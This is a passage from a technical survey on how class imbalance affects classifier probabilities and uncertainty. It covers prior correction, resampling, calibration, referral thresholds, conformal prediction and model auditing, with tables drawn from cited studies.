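| −ln π | 6.80 | 2.20 |
| Corrected logit | 6.80 | 2.21 |
| Corrected probability | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The correction raises the cat logit by ln 100 ≈ 4.6 relative to the dog logit, which exactly cancels the reduction given by the odds formula. With τ = 1, the corrected logits give the same answers as Collell and colleagues' rule of dividing each probability by its class prior.

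The correction adds the same amount to the cat logit for every picture, so it adds no information about cats. Suppose the 50 remaining cats are all tabbies, and the network gives a black cat a probability of 0.001 where an ideal network would give 0.497. The correction multiplies the odds by 100, which raises the probability to 0.091, so the network still classifies the cat as a dog, with a confidence of 0.91. The correction also magnifies mistakes on dogs. If the network wrongly gives a dog a cat probability of 0.02, the corrected probability is 0.67, and the dog is classified as a cat.

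The method therefore needs accurate small probabilities. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls this the calibration assumption, meaning that the network must correctly model the class probabilities in its training data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points to a second assumption, that the pictures of each class follow the same distribution in training and in use. It argues that this is hard to satisfy for a class with little data, because new examples vary more than the few in the training set.

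Menon and colleagues tested the correction on four image datasets with many rare classes. The two CIFAR sets had an imbalance ratio of 100. The table gives the balanced error (one minus the average recall) on the test set, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | No correction | τ = 1 | Best τ | Built into the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 22.6% | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 58.2% | 57.9% | 56.1% |
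| ImageNet | 53.1% | 49.7% | 49.6% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% | 33.6% |

The basic correction reduced the error by 3.4 to 4.7 percentage points, but most of the error remained. The best τ is the one that gave the lowest error, so its column probably shows the most that tuning could achieve.

A correction strength τ other than 1 helps when the network is overconfident, because τ = 2 gives the same answers, though not the same probabilities, as halving all the logits and then correcting with τ = 1. Suppose a cat photo has a probability of 0.8 under balanced data, and a network trained at r = 0.01 doubles every difference between logits. The odds of cat should be 0.04 but come out as 0.0016. The basic correction raises them to 0.16, so the network still answers dog. Halving the logits first returns the odds to 0.04, and the correction then raises them to 4, a probability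 of 0.8. A user who wants probabilities as well as answers should therefore rescale the logits before subtracting ln π.

*Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates the prior from the network's own predictions, because the training frequencies are the wrong numbers to divide out if the network has not learned the training probabilities accurately. Both methods are consistent with the 2026 finding by Zhu and colleagues that a correction strength of 1 was rarely best on imbalanced image data.

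Menon and colleagues also found that rescaling the last layer's weight vectors was ineffective when they trained the network with Adam, a standard training algorithm. Common classes had longer vectors when the researchers used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but not when they used Adam.

The user should apply the correction only once, either after training or inside the loss. Subtracting ln π gives the right probabilities when all classes are equally common in use. If they aren't, for example because cats make up 5% of the pictures, the user should also add the logarithm of each class's share in use.

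### Oversampling, undersampling and synthetic examples

Many users change the training data instead. Random oversampling repeats examples of the rare class until the classes are equal in size. Random undersampling discards examples of the common class, which makes that class scarce too. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates new examples of the rare class by picking an example, finding one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, and placing a new point at a random position on the line between the two. All three methods raise the rare class's share of the training data, but none adds real examples. SMOTE's points lie between existing examples, so if all 50 cats in the training data are tabbies, it will not produce a black one.

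Resampling to equal sizes applies the odds formula in reverse, so the model overestimates the rare class's probability, as in the earlier case-control example.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this with logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input. They used the calibration intercept, the amount to add to every logit so that the average predicted risk matches the actual rate. The ideal value is 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates the risk. For event rates of 30%, 10% and 1%, the odds formula predicts intercepts of −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60 after resampling. The medians in their simulations were −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5 or lower, while models trained on the original data stayed within 0.05 of zero. Refitting the intercept removed nearly all of the shift.

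Neural networks behave similarly. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. In one task, a neural network predicted which of 253,680 survey respondents had diabetes (13.9% did).

| Training data | AUC | Brier score | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.098 | −0.09 | 0.91 |
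| Oversampled | 0.82 | 0.173 | −1.71 | 0.90 |
| Undersampled | 0.82 | 0.183 | −1.83 | 0.98 |
| SMOTE | 0.80 | 0.160 | −1.47 | 0.62 |

The odds formula predicts an intercept of −1.82. A model that gave every respondent a risk of 13.9% would have a Brier score of 0.120, better than that of any resampled network, although those networks rank respondents far better than chance.

The calibration slope shows whether the probabilities are too extreme (below 1) or too moderate (above 1). SMOTE's slope of 0.62 means that its probabilities were too extreme as well as too high, and shifting all the logits by a constant cannot correct the slope. When Carriero and colleagues refitted the intercepts of models trained on resampled data, the average predicted risk became correct but the slopes did not change, and few of these models were then better calibrated than models trained on the original data.

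All these studies tested on patients among whom the event was as rare as in the original training data. In a withholding experiment with a balanced test set, the same upward shift moves the rare class's probabilities in the right direction. Whether resampling to equal class sizes helps or harms therefore depends, as with prior correction, on how common the class is where the model is used.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed the research on SMOTE and ran their own benchmark on tabular data, where SMOTE gave a worse Brier score than no resampling in 470 of 636 comparisons. They also found 14 studies, nearly all in health care, that measured calibration with and without oversampling. Nine found that oversampling worsened calibration, four found no harm and one had mixed results. But only two of the 110 published applications of SMOTE that they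 read in full assessed calibration.

Resampling helps a model recognise more of the rare class. In the review's benchmark, SMOTE gave a higher G-mean (the geometric mean of the two classes' recalls) than no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' data on ovarian tumours, of which about a fifth were malignant, a model trained on the original data recognised 31% of the malignant tumours at a cut-off of 0.5. After resampling, models recognised about 70%, but their recall for benign tumours fell from 96% to about 76%.

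However, lowering the original model's cut-off to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect as resampling without changing the probabilities. A user who needs only a yes or no can therefore move the cut-off. A user who needs only a ranking, such as a clinic with time to examine its 20 riskiest patients, loses little by resampling and usually gains nothing, since a constant shift in the logits does not change the order. Across Andersen and colleagues' datasets, the typical change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01.

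Resampling sometimes improves ranking. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with an event rate of 2%, every form of resampling improved the ranking by support vector machines and random forests but worsened the ranking by boosted trees. In Andersen and colleagues' intensive care study, undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

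Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusions to tabular data. For images, Buda and colleagues found that repeating examples of the rare class worked best in most settings, and Kang and colleagues gained much accuracy by retraining the last layer on balanced batches. Users can correct the probabilities after such training. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that adjusts the outputs of a model trained on balanced data to the original class frequencies. In the paper's tests, the formula generally improved calibration and left the AUC unchanged.

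### Weighting the loss

Weighting the loss also acts only on frequency, and its effect can fade in long training, as Byrd and Lipton found.

Weighting did help in one recent study of confident errors. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, examined networks that label sequences of supercomputer log messages as normal or anomalous. Anomalies made up 0.49% to 32% of the data across the four datasets. The networks were often more than 0.9 confident when they mistook an anomaly for normal operation, but much closer to undecided when they raised a false alarm.

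Without any remedy, the average confidence of the errors was 0.996. Weighting the loss by class reduced it to 0.718, but oversampling, undersampling and balanced batches reduced it only slightly. In theory, these methods should have the same effect as weighting, and the study does not explain the difference.

An average of 0.718 is still high, because with two classes the lowest possible confidence is 0.5. By the odds formula, weighting would have to multiply the odds of an anomaly by about 98 to reduce the confidence of a single missed anomaly from 0.996 to 0.718. Weighting also changes which anomalies a detector misses, so the two averages cover different errors, and the drop between them does not measure how far the confidence in any particular error fell.

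### Calibrating each class separately

The last remedy adjusts the network's confidence without changing its answers. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T, which the user chooses to make confidence match accuracy on held-out examples. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident. Li, Wang and Lu found that this hardly changed the confidence of wrong predictions. On the logs of one supercomputer, a detector's average confidence on its errors fell from 0.990 to 0.975. Nearly all its predictions were correct, so a single T chosen to suit all of them had little effect on its confidence in the few errors.

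A shared temperature also fails when classes need opposite corrections. The invented network described earlier had a confidence of 0.70 and a precision of 0.97 on the pictures it assigned to the withheld class, and a confidence of 0.94 and a precision of 0.71 on those it classified as dogs. If each prediction is a choice between two classes, T = 2 lowers the dog confidence to 0.80, much closer to the precision. But it also lowers the confidence for the withheld class, which was already too low, to 0.60.

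Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address this in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* with MOVAL, a tool that fits separate parameters for each class, such as a temperature, so that the class's average confidence matches its measured performance on held-out data. They designed it to estimate how well a network performs on new, unlabelled data, and it reduced the error of these estimates by 43% in real-world classification tasks. Because this result concerns averages, individual predictions can still be confident and wrong.

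The earlier plots of a class's predicted probability against its actual share test a stricter standard, which *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) calls classwise calibration. These plots need enough items at each probability, and a rare class has few.

Suppose the user holds out 20 items of a rare class and the network classifies 14 correctly, with a confidence of 0.85 on each. The measured accuracy is 0.70, and its standard error is

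√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20) = 0.10

The network looks overconfident by 0.15, but if its true accuracy were 0.85, it would still get 14 or fewer right about one time in 15. The fitted temperature is even less certain than the accuracy. With two classes, lowering the confidence from 0.85 to 0.70 requires a temperature of T = 2.0. T would be 1.25 if the measured accuracy had been one standard error higher, and 4.3 if it had been one standard error lower. The table shows how slowly the uncertainty shrinks.

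| Held-out items | Standard error at 70% accuracy | 95% interval for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

Grouping the items by predicted class usually leaves even fewer. Dividing the 20 items among ten confidence bins would leave two per bin, so each bin's accuracy could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

Real evaluations have this problem. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study at one centre in Vietnam, had only 13 deaths in its test set. A random forest identified 84.6% of them and a boosted-tree model 76.9%, a difference of one patient. The calibration intercepts ranged from −1.00 to −1.91, which means the models overestimated risk. The study attributes this to aggressive imbalance correction. Li, Wang and Lu had millions of log messages but still had to provide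 a second held-out set for cases where the first contained no errors of the kind they needed.

Holding out pictures for calibration also leaves fewer for training. At r = 0.02, a CIFAR-10 class has 100 pictures left, and reserving 20 of them removes a fifth of the class's training data. Cross-validation avoids much of this loss. The user trains five networks, leaving a different fifth of the data out of each, and pools their predictions on the left-out pictures. Calibration then uses all 100 pictures, which halves the standard error to about 0.05, though the temperature comes from networks trained on slightly less data than the final one. Prior correction with τ = 1 needs no held-out pictures, because it uses only the number of training pictures in each class.

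## Relying on uncertainty scores when one class is rare

Most users of a classifier apply a rule to its confidence scores instead of reading each one. For example, they may send every prediction with a confidence below 0.9 to a person. If the network makes confident errors on a rare class, those errors can get past the rule without visibly changing the overall figures that users normally watch.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

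Suppose a network sorts 10,000 pictures, of which 100 belong to a rare class. Its users accept every answer with a confidence above 0.9, and a person checks the rest.

| | Common classes | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 8,930 | 16 |
| Right but referred | 470 | 24 |
| Wrong and referred | 350 | 24 |
| Wrong but accepted | 150 | 36 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 |

The system works much worse on the rare class than it does overall. The person checks 868 pictures, and only 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. On the rare class, however, the system refers 60% of its right answers to the person, compared with 5% on the common classes, and accepts 36 of its 60 mistakes. As a result, 69% of the rare-class pictures that nobody checks have the wrong label.

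A spot check would probably not reveal this. A random sample of 500 accepted answers would contain about two missed pictures of the rare class, and they would look like ordinary errors. The users need a set of pictures known to belong to the rare class to count how many are accepted with a wrong label.

Raising the threshold for every class adds many unnecessary referrals. If half of the accepted right answers have a confidence between 0.9 and 0.99, a threshold of 0.99 adds about 4,500 referrals, nearly all of them correctly classified pictures of common classes. A rule based on the probability of the rare class itself adds fewer. If the network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.93 for dog and 0.05 for cat, its confidence is high, but the cat probability is five times the base rate of 0.01. A rule that refers every picture with a cat probability above 0.03 would catch this picture,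 but it would miss a cat with a cat probability of 0.001.

Some systems add a second network that estimates whether the classifier's answer is right. Li, Zheng and Zhang (2021), in *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty*, pointed out that most of the classifier's answers are right, so this estimator trains on few errors and learns to give nearly every answer a low uncertainty. They changed the training to put less weight on the most common uncertainty values. On CIFAR-10, with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the estimator's balanced accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 71.9% to 78.8%, where accepting every answer would score 50%. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, rose by only 3.5 points, so part of the gain probably came from moving the scores relative to the threshold. All ten CIFAR-10 classes had full data, so the test does not show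 whether the change helps with a rare class.

### Setting a limit on missed cancers

In breast screening, cancer is the rare class and the one that matters most. Radiologists read every scan, and nearly all are normal. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, tested whether a network could dismiss some of the normal scans without a radiologist reading them. The network scores each image for cancer, and the system dismisses a case only if its highest image score is below a threshold.

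They set the threshold by recall for cancer, not by confidence. Using a fifth of the cases, they chose the highest threshold that kept at least 98% of the cancers out of the dismissed group, then applied it unchanged to the other four fifths. One dataset, from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, had 5,997 cases, 149 of them with cancer. A fifth of that dataset contains about 30 cancers, so a recall of at least 98% means keeping all of them, and the lowest-scoring cancer determines the threshold.

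The system dismissed 19.7% of the remaining 4,797 cases, or about 947. Shafie and colleagues calculated with 99% confidence that at most 0.70% of dismissed cases have cancer, which is the limit that one cancer among the 947 would give.

A limit of this kind gives weak protection when the class is very rare. Cancer made up 2.5% of these cases, so dismissing scans at random would far exceed a limit of 0.70%. If cancer made up only 0.5% of cases, a system could dismiss every scan unread and still meet that limit. The recall target prevents this, but the data give weaker evidence that the system meets it. The system missed one cancer out of 119, a recall of 99.2%, but the same statistical method puts the upper limit on the share of missed cancers at about 5.5%, so the true recall could be below 95%. Showing a recall of 98% with 99% confidence would require testing the system on at least 228 cancers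 without missing any.

With ordinary training, the threshold that kept all 30 cancers in the first group of cases missed at least three of the 119 in the second, so that network did not meet the target. The best version recalculated a provisional threshold before each pass through the training data, using cases held out for the purpose, and penalised every cancer image that scored below or just above it.

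On a second dataset, with 486 cancers, this version dismissed 14.3% of cases at the 98% target, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training. Yet its AUC was the lowest of the five versions tested, at 0.714. AUC measures how well a network ranks all cases, so it is a poor guide to the few cancers that get very low scores.

The threshold also has to suit the population. When Shafie and colleagues trained the network on the second dataset and applied it to the Canadian one, they used Canadian cases to choose a new threshold, and the system dismissed 13.0%. They warn that the limit describes the cases they evaluated and does not guarantee future clinical safety.

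### Filtering predictions by uncertainty

Researchers sometimes analyze only the predictions with low uncertainty. Saran and colleagues did this with their Bayesian network for 27 RNA-binding proteins, keeping a prediction if the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability was below 0.1. This left 65% of the test sequences. The table shows the share kept for some of the proteins. Average precision is high when the network ranks a protein's own sequences above the others.

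| Protein | Training sequences | Test sequences | Share kept | Average precision before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBNL1 | 7,354 | 1,119 | 85% | 0.89, 0.92 |
| FUS | 3,740 | 540 | 60% | 0.30, 0.32 |
| QKI | 703 | 90 | 63% | 0.46, 0.50 |
| EIF3A | 314 | 37 | 73% | 0.03, 0.03 |
| PAPD5 | 148 | 24 | 50% | 0.01, 0.02 |

On average, the filter kept 57% of the sequences of the five smallest classes and 68% of those of the five largest. Much of that gap comes from MBNL1. Without it, the five largest remaining classes average 64%. The filter therefore discards sequences from rare classes somewhat more often, but the effect is uneven. PAPD5 has only 24 test sequences, so its figure has a standard error of ten percentage points.

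The filter still worsens the class imbalance. The test set had 47 MBNL1 sequences for every PAPD5 sequence before filtering and 79 afterwards. A new network trained on the filtered predictions would start from the more imbalanced data.

A high share of sequences passing the filter is not necessarily good for a rare class either, because the share includes sequences that the network assigned to another protein. For EIF3A, 73% of sequences passed, but an average precision of 0.03 suggests that the network rarely recognised them, so most of those that passed may have been confident mistakes.

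When missing a rare class has serious consequences, Saran and colleagues recommend setting the threshold separately for each class or reporting the share of sequences kept in each class. However, a per-class threshold has to use the predicted class, because the true class is unknown when the filter runs. It can keep correct predictions of the rare class, but it can't remove rare-class sequences that the network confidently assigns to other classes.

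### Finding wrong labels

Many datasets contain labelling mistakes, and programs that look for them often use a classifier's probabilities. The program gives each training example a trust score, which is low if the classifier assigns a low probability to the example's label. Users then relabel or delete the examples with the lowest scores.

The scores are biased against rare classes. Suppose spam makes up 10% of a set of text messages. By the odds formula, a spam message that would have a 0.8 probability of being spam under balanced data gets only 0.31 at these frequencies. A legitimate message with equally strong evidence gets 0.97 for its own label. The program therefore assigns much lower confidence to the spam label, even though both labels are correct.

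*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem on a toy dataset of 100 points, with 10% in the smaller class. The program flagged every example of that class as suspicious. On a real collection of text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, the five examples it ranked most suspicious were all labeled "spam", three of them correctly. Deleting such examples lowers r for a class that is already scarce, and a classifier retrained on the remaining data will be even less confident about that class's examples.

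Chibane and colleagues then calibrated the classifiers on held-out examples before computing the scores. The most suspicious text messages now included two spam messages labelled "legitimate", the most important kind of error to find for a spam filter. Across 19 text and tabular datasets, the uncalibrated programs removed examples of small classes faster than examples in general, while the calibrated ones removed both at about the same rate. Classifiers trained on the cleaned data also had significantly lower test loss for all four detection methods. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and the gain levelled off in the hundreds. A simpler adjustment, which shifts each class's scores so that their averages match, made little difference.

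The gain from calibration is a little surprising, because the 0.31 in the spam example is a correct probability when spam is that rare, and strict calibration would not change it. The classifiers probably gave small classes lower probabilities than their frequency justified, and calibration corrected this. All of them were linear models, so the size of the gain may differ for a deep network that has memorised its training labels.

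Users can check for this bias before they delete anything. If a class makes up 10% of the labels but 60% of the examples marked for deletion, the program is probably marking examples because their class is rare, unless that class's labels are much worse. A person can find out which by checking about 50 of the marked labels.

### Choosing what to label next

Labelling is expensive, so some projects use active learning. A program ranks the unlabelled examples by the network's uncertainty, a person labels the most uncertain ones, and the network trains again. This should find more examples of a rare class if the network is uncertain about them. But if cats are the rare class and the network classifies them as dogs with a probability of 0.99, they rank at the bottom and stay unlabelled.

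Atighehchian, Branchaud-Charron and Lacoste (2020), in *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library*, tested this on CIFAR-100. They removed 75% of the pictures from 10, 25 or 50 of its 100 classes and used MC dropout to score the remaining pictures. They labelled 100 pictures at a time, starting from 500. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) after 20,000 labels, averaged over five runs.

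| Classes cut by 75% | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.94 | 3.71 |
| 25 | 3.61 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| 50 | 3.66 | 4.07 | 3.76 |

Mutual information beat random choice in every row, and entropy did worse than random choice. This fits the theory, since entropy includes aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels do not reduce. Mutual information's gain over random choice was 0.14 with 10 or 25 scarce classes and 0.10 with 50, which does not support Atighehchian and colleagues' conclusion that the gain becomes clearer as more classes are scarce.

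The losses are also very high. A network that gave all 100 classes the same probability would have a loss of ln 100, or 4.61, and the networks trained on high-entropy pictures had a higher loss than that after 5,000 labels. The reported loss also covers all classes together, so the improvement may not have come from the scarce ones. Their test on traffic-camera pictures is better evidence for rare classes, because choosing uncertain pictures improved the network's scores on two difficult, underrepresented classes, bicycles and single-unit trucks.

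*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) reported a less favourable result on a long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50. It compared choosing pictures by uncertainty with methods that also make the chosen pictures differ from one another. The paper's own method estimates how badly calibrated the network is on each unlabelled picture, using labelled pictures that received similar probabilities. It then picks the worst-calibrated pictures and breaks ties by choosing those with lower confidence.

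| How the program chose pictures | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 61.9% |
| Highest mutual information | 62.8% |
| Lowest confidence | 63.4% |
| Variety | 64.0% |
| Variety and uncertainty together | 64.6% |
| Worst calibration, then lowest confidence | 65.0% |
| The same, with variety added | 66.5% |

Bui and colleagues explain that uncalibrated uncertainty biased the selection, while selecting for variety gave a more even mix of classes. Still, every uncertainty score in the table beat random choice. Both papers therefore found that mutual information helps a little with imbalanced data. Their results differ mainly on the simpler scores, which helped in the 2025 paper and hurt in the 2020 paper, perhaps because the earlier networks were so poor.

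A project can guard against the worst case, in which the network confidently misclassifies the rare class, by also labeling some randomly chosen pictures. If 3% of the random pictures show cats but only 0.5% of the pictures chosen for their uncertainty do, the network is probably mistaking cats for something else with high confidence. A random sample of 1,000 pictures would include about 30 cats, which is enough to notice the difference.

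### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible classes and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. For each picture in a held-out calibration set, the user computes a score, for example one minus the probability the network gave the correct class.
2. For a guarantee of 90% with n calibration pictures, the user sorts the scores and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 pictures, this is the 900th lowest.
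3. For a new picture, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A picture with probabilities of 0.70 for dog, 0.20 for cat and 0.10 for fox gets the set {dog, cat}. The guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the network is, as long as the new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures.

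The 90% coverage guarantee holds only on average over all pictures. If cats make up 1% of the pictures and a typical cat gets a cat probability of 0.05, hardly any of the sets for cat pictures will contain the right class. The average still reaches 90% if the sets for the other classes contain the right class 90.9% of the time.

Researchers check for this by measuring the coverage of each class separately. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) uses a common summary, the average distance between each class's coverage and the target. If one class has 0% coverage and the others have 90.9%, this average is 9.8 percentage points with ten classes but only 1.8 points with 100. The summary can therefore hide one failed class among many, and users who care about a particular class should look at that class's own coverage.

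Setting a separate threshold for each class guarantees coverage for each class. The guarantee still holds if a class becomes more or less common, as long as its pictures look the same. However, the sets are larger. If one cat in ten gets a cat probability below 0.002, covering 90% of cats means including "cat" in the set for every picture with a cat probability of at least 0.002, which could include most of the dogs.

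A 90% guarantee also needs at least nine calibration pictures of the class, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19. With fewer, the threshold does not exist, and the guarantee holds only if every set includes the class. Even with 20 pictures, the true coverage of the class varies around the target depending on which pictures are chosen, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points.

This becomes impractical with thousands of classes. If 3,000 species in a collection have fewer than nine calibration pictures, every set contains at least 3,000 names. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) say that existing methods produce either small sets that cover rare classes poorly or extremely large sets that cover them well. They propose two compromises, tested on plant pictures in 1,081 classes and on iNaturalist 2018. One uses a score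 that adjusts the softmax output for how common each class is, and aims to maximize average per-class coverage. The other sets each class's threshold somewhere between the shared one and its own. For example, if the shared threshold is 0.85 and a rare species' own is 0.99, a threshold halfway between them, 0.92, adds the species to a set whenever its probability is at least 0.08.

Both methods still guarantee coverage on average, but not for any particular class. They let the user trade set size against coverage of rare classes.

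### Auditing a model whose training data are unknown

Someone who downloads or buys a classifier often does not know what its training data contained. The supplier may have had few pictures of some class, or may have removed them deliberately, perhaps for legal reasons. Saran and colleagues suggest that uncertainty methods can help reveal such gaps, and their Bayesian network did become less certain when it predicted the cell type whose training data they had reduced. But they could compare it with a version trained on balanced data, whereas an auditor usually has only the finished model.

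Without that comparison, high uncertainty on a class need not mean that the class has too few examples. The class may instead closely resemble another class or make up a small share of the training data, or the auditor's test pictures may be blurrier than the training pictures.

Uncertainty scores can't show whether a gap in the training data was deliberate. A supplier who deleted 90% of the cat pictures and one who never collected them could end up with the same training set, and so the same model. Only records of how the supplier gathered the data can distinguish the two cases.

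Low uncertainty is even weaker evidence that the data were complete. A network can confidently assign examples of a missing class to the class they most resemble, and the ensemble of Saran and colleagues became more certain about the protein QKI after that protein became relatively rare. The supplier may also have rescaled the logits with a temperature below 1, which can make a model appear confident about a class it has barely learned.

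If the supplier provides only output probabilities, the auditor can compute confidence and entropy but not mutual information. Saran and colleagues propose comparing the items that different methods rate as most uncertain, which needs neither labels nor a reference model. But for the thinned cell type, the 100 most uncertain cells from the Bayesian network and the 100 from the ensemble did not overlap at all in three of five runs.

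Labelled examples give a more direct answer. With 200 pictures of each class, an auditor can measure recall to within about 3.5 percentage points (one standard error) and see which wrong classes the model chooses. If the model recognises 50% of the cats and a network of similar design trained on complete data recognises 85%, a shortage of cats in the training data is a likely cause, whatever the model's confidence. An auditor with enough computing power can also train the same design at several values of r and see which version's recall and errors most resemble the supplier's. This gives only a rough estimate of r, because a different training recipe or pretrained features can change recall as much as a moderate shortage does.
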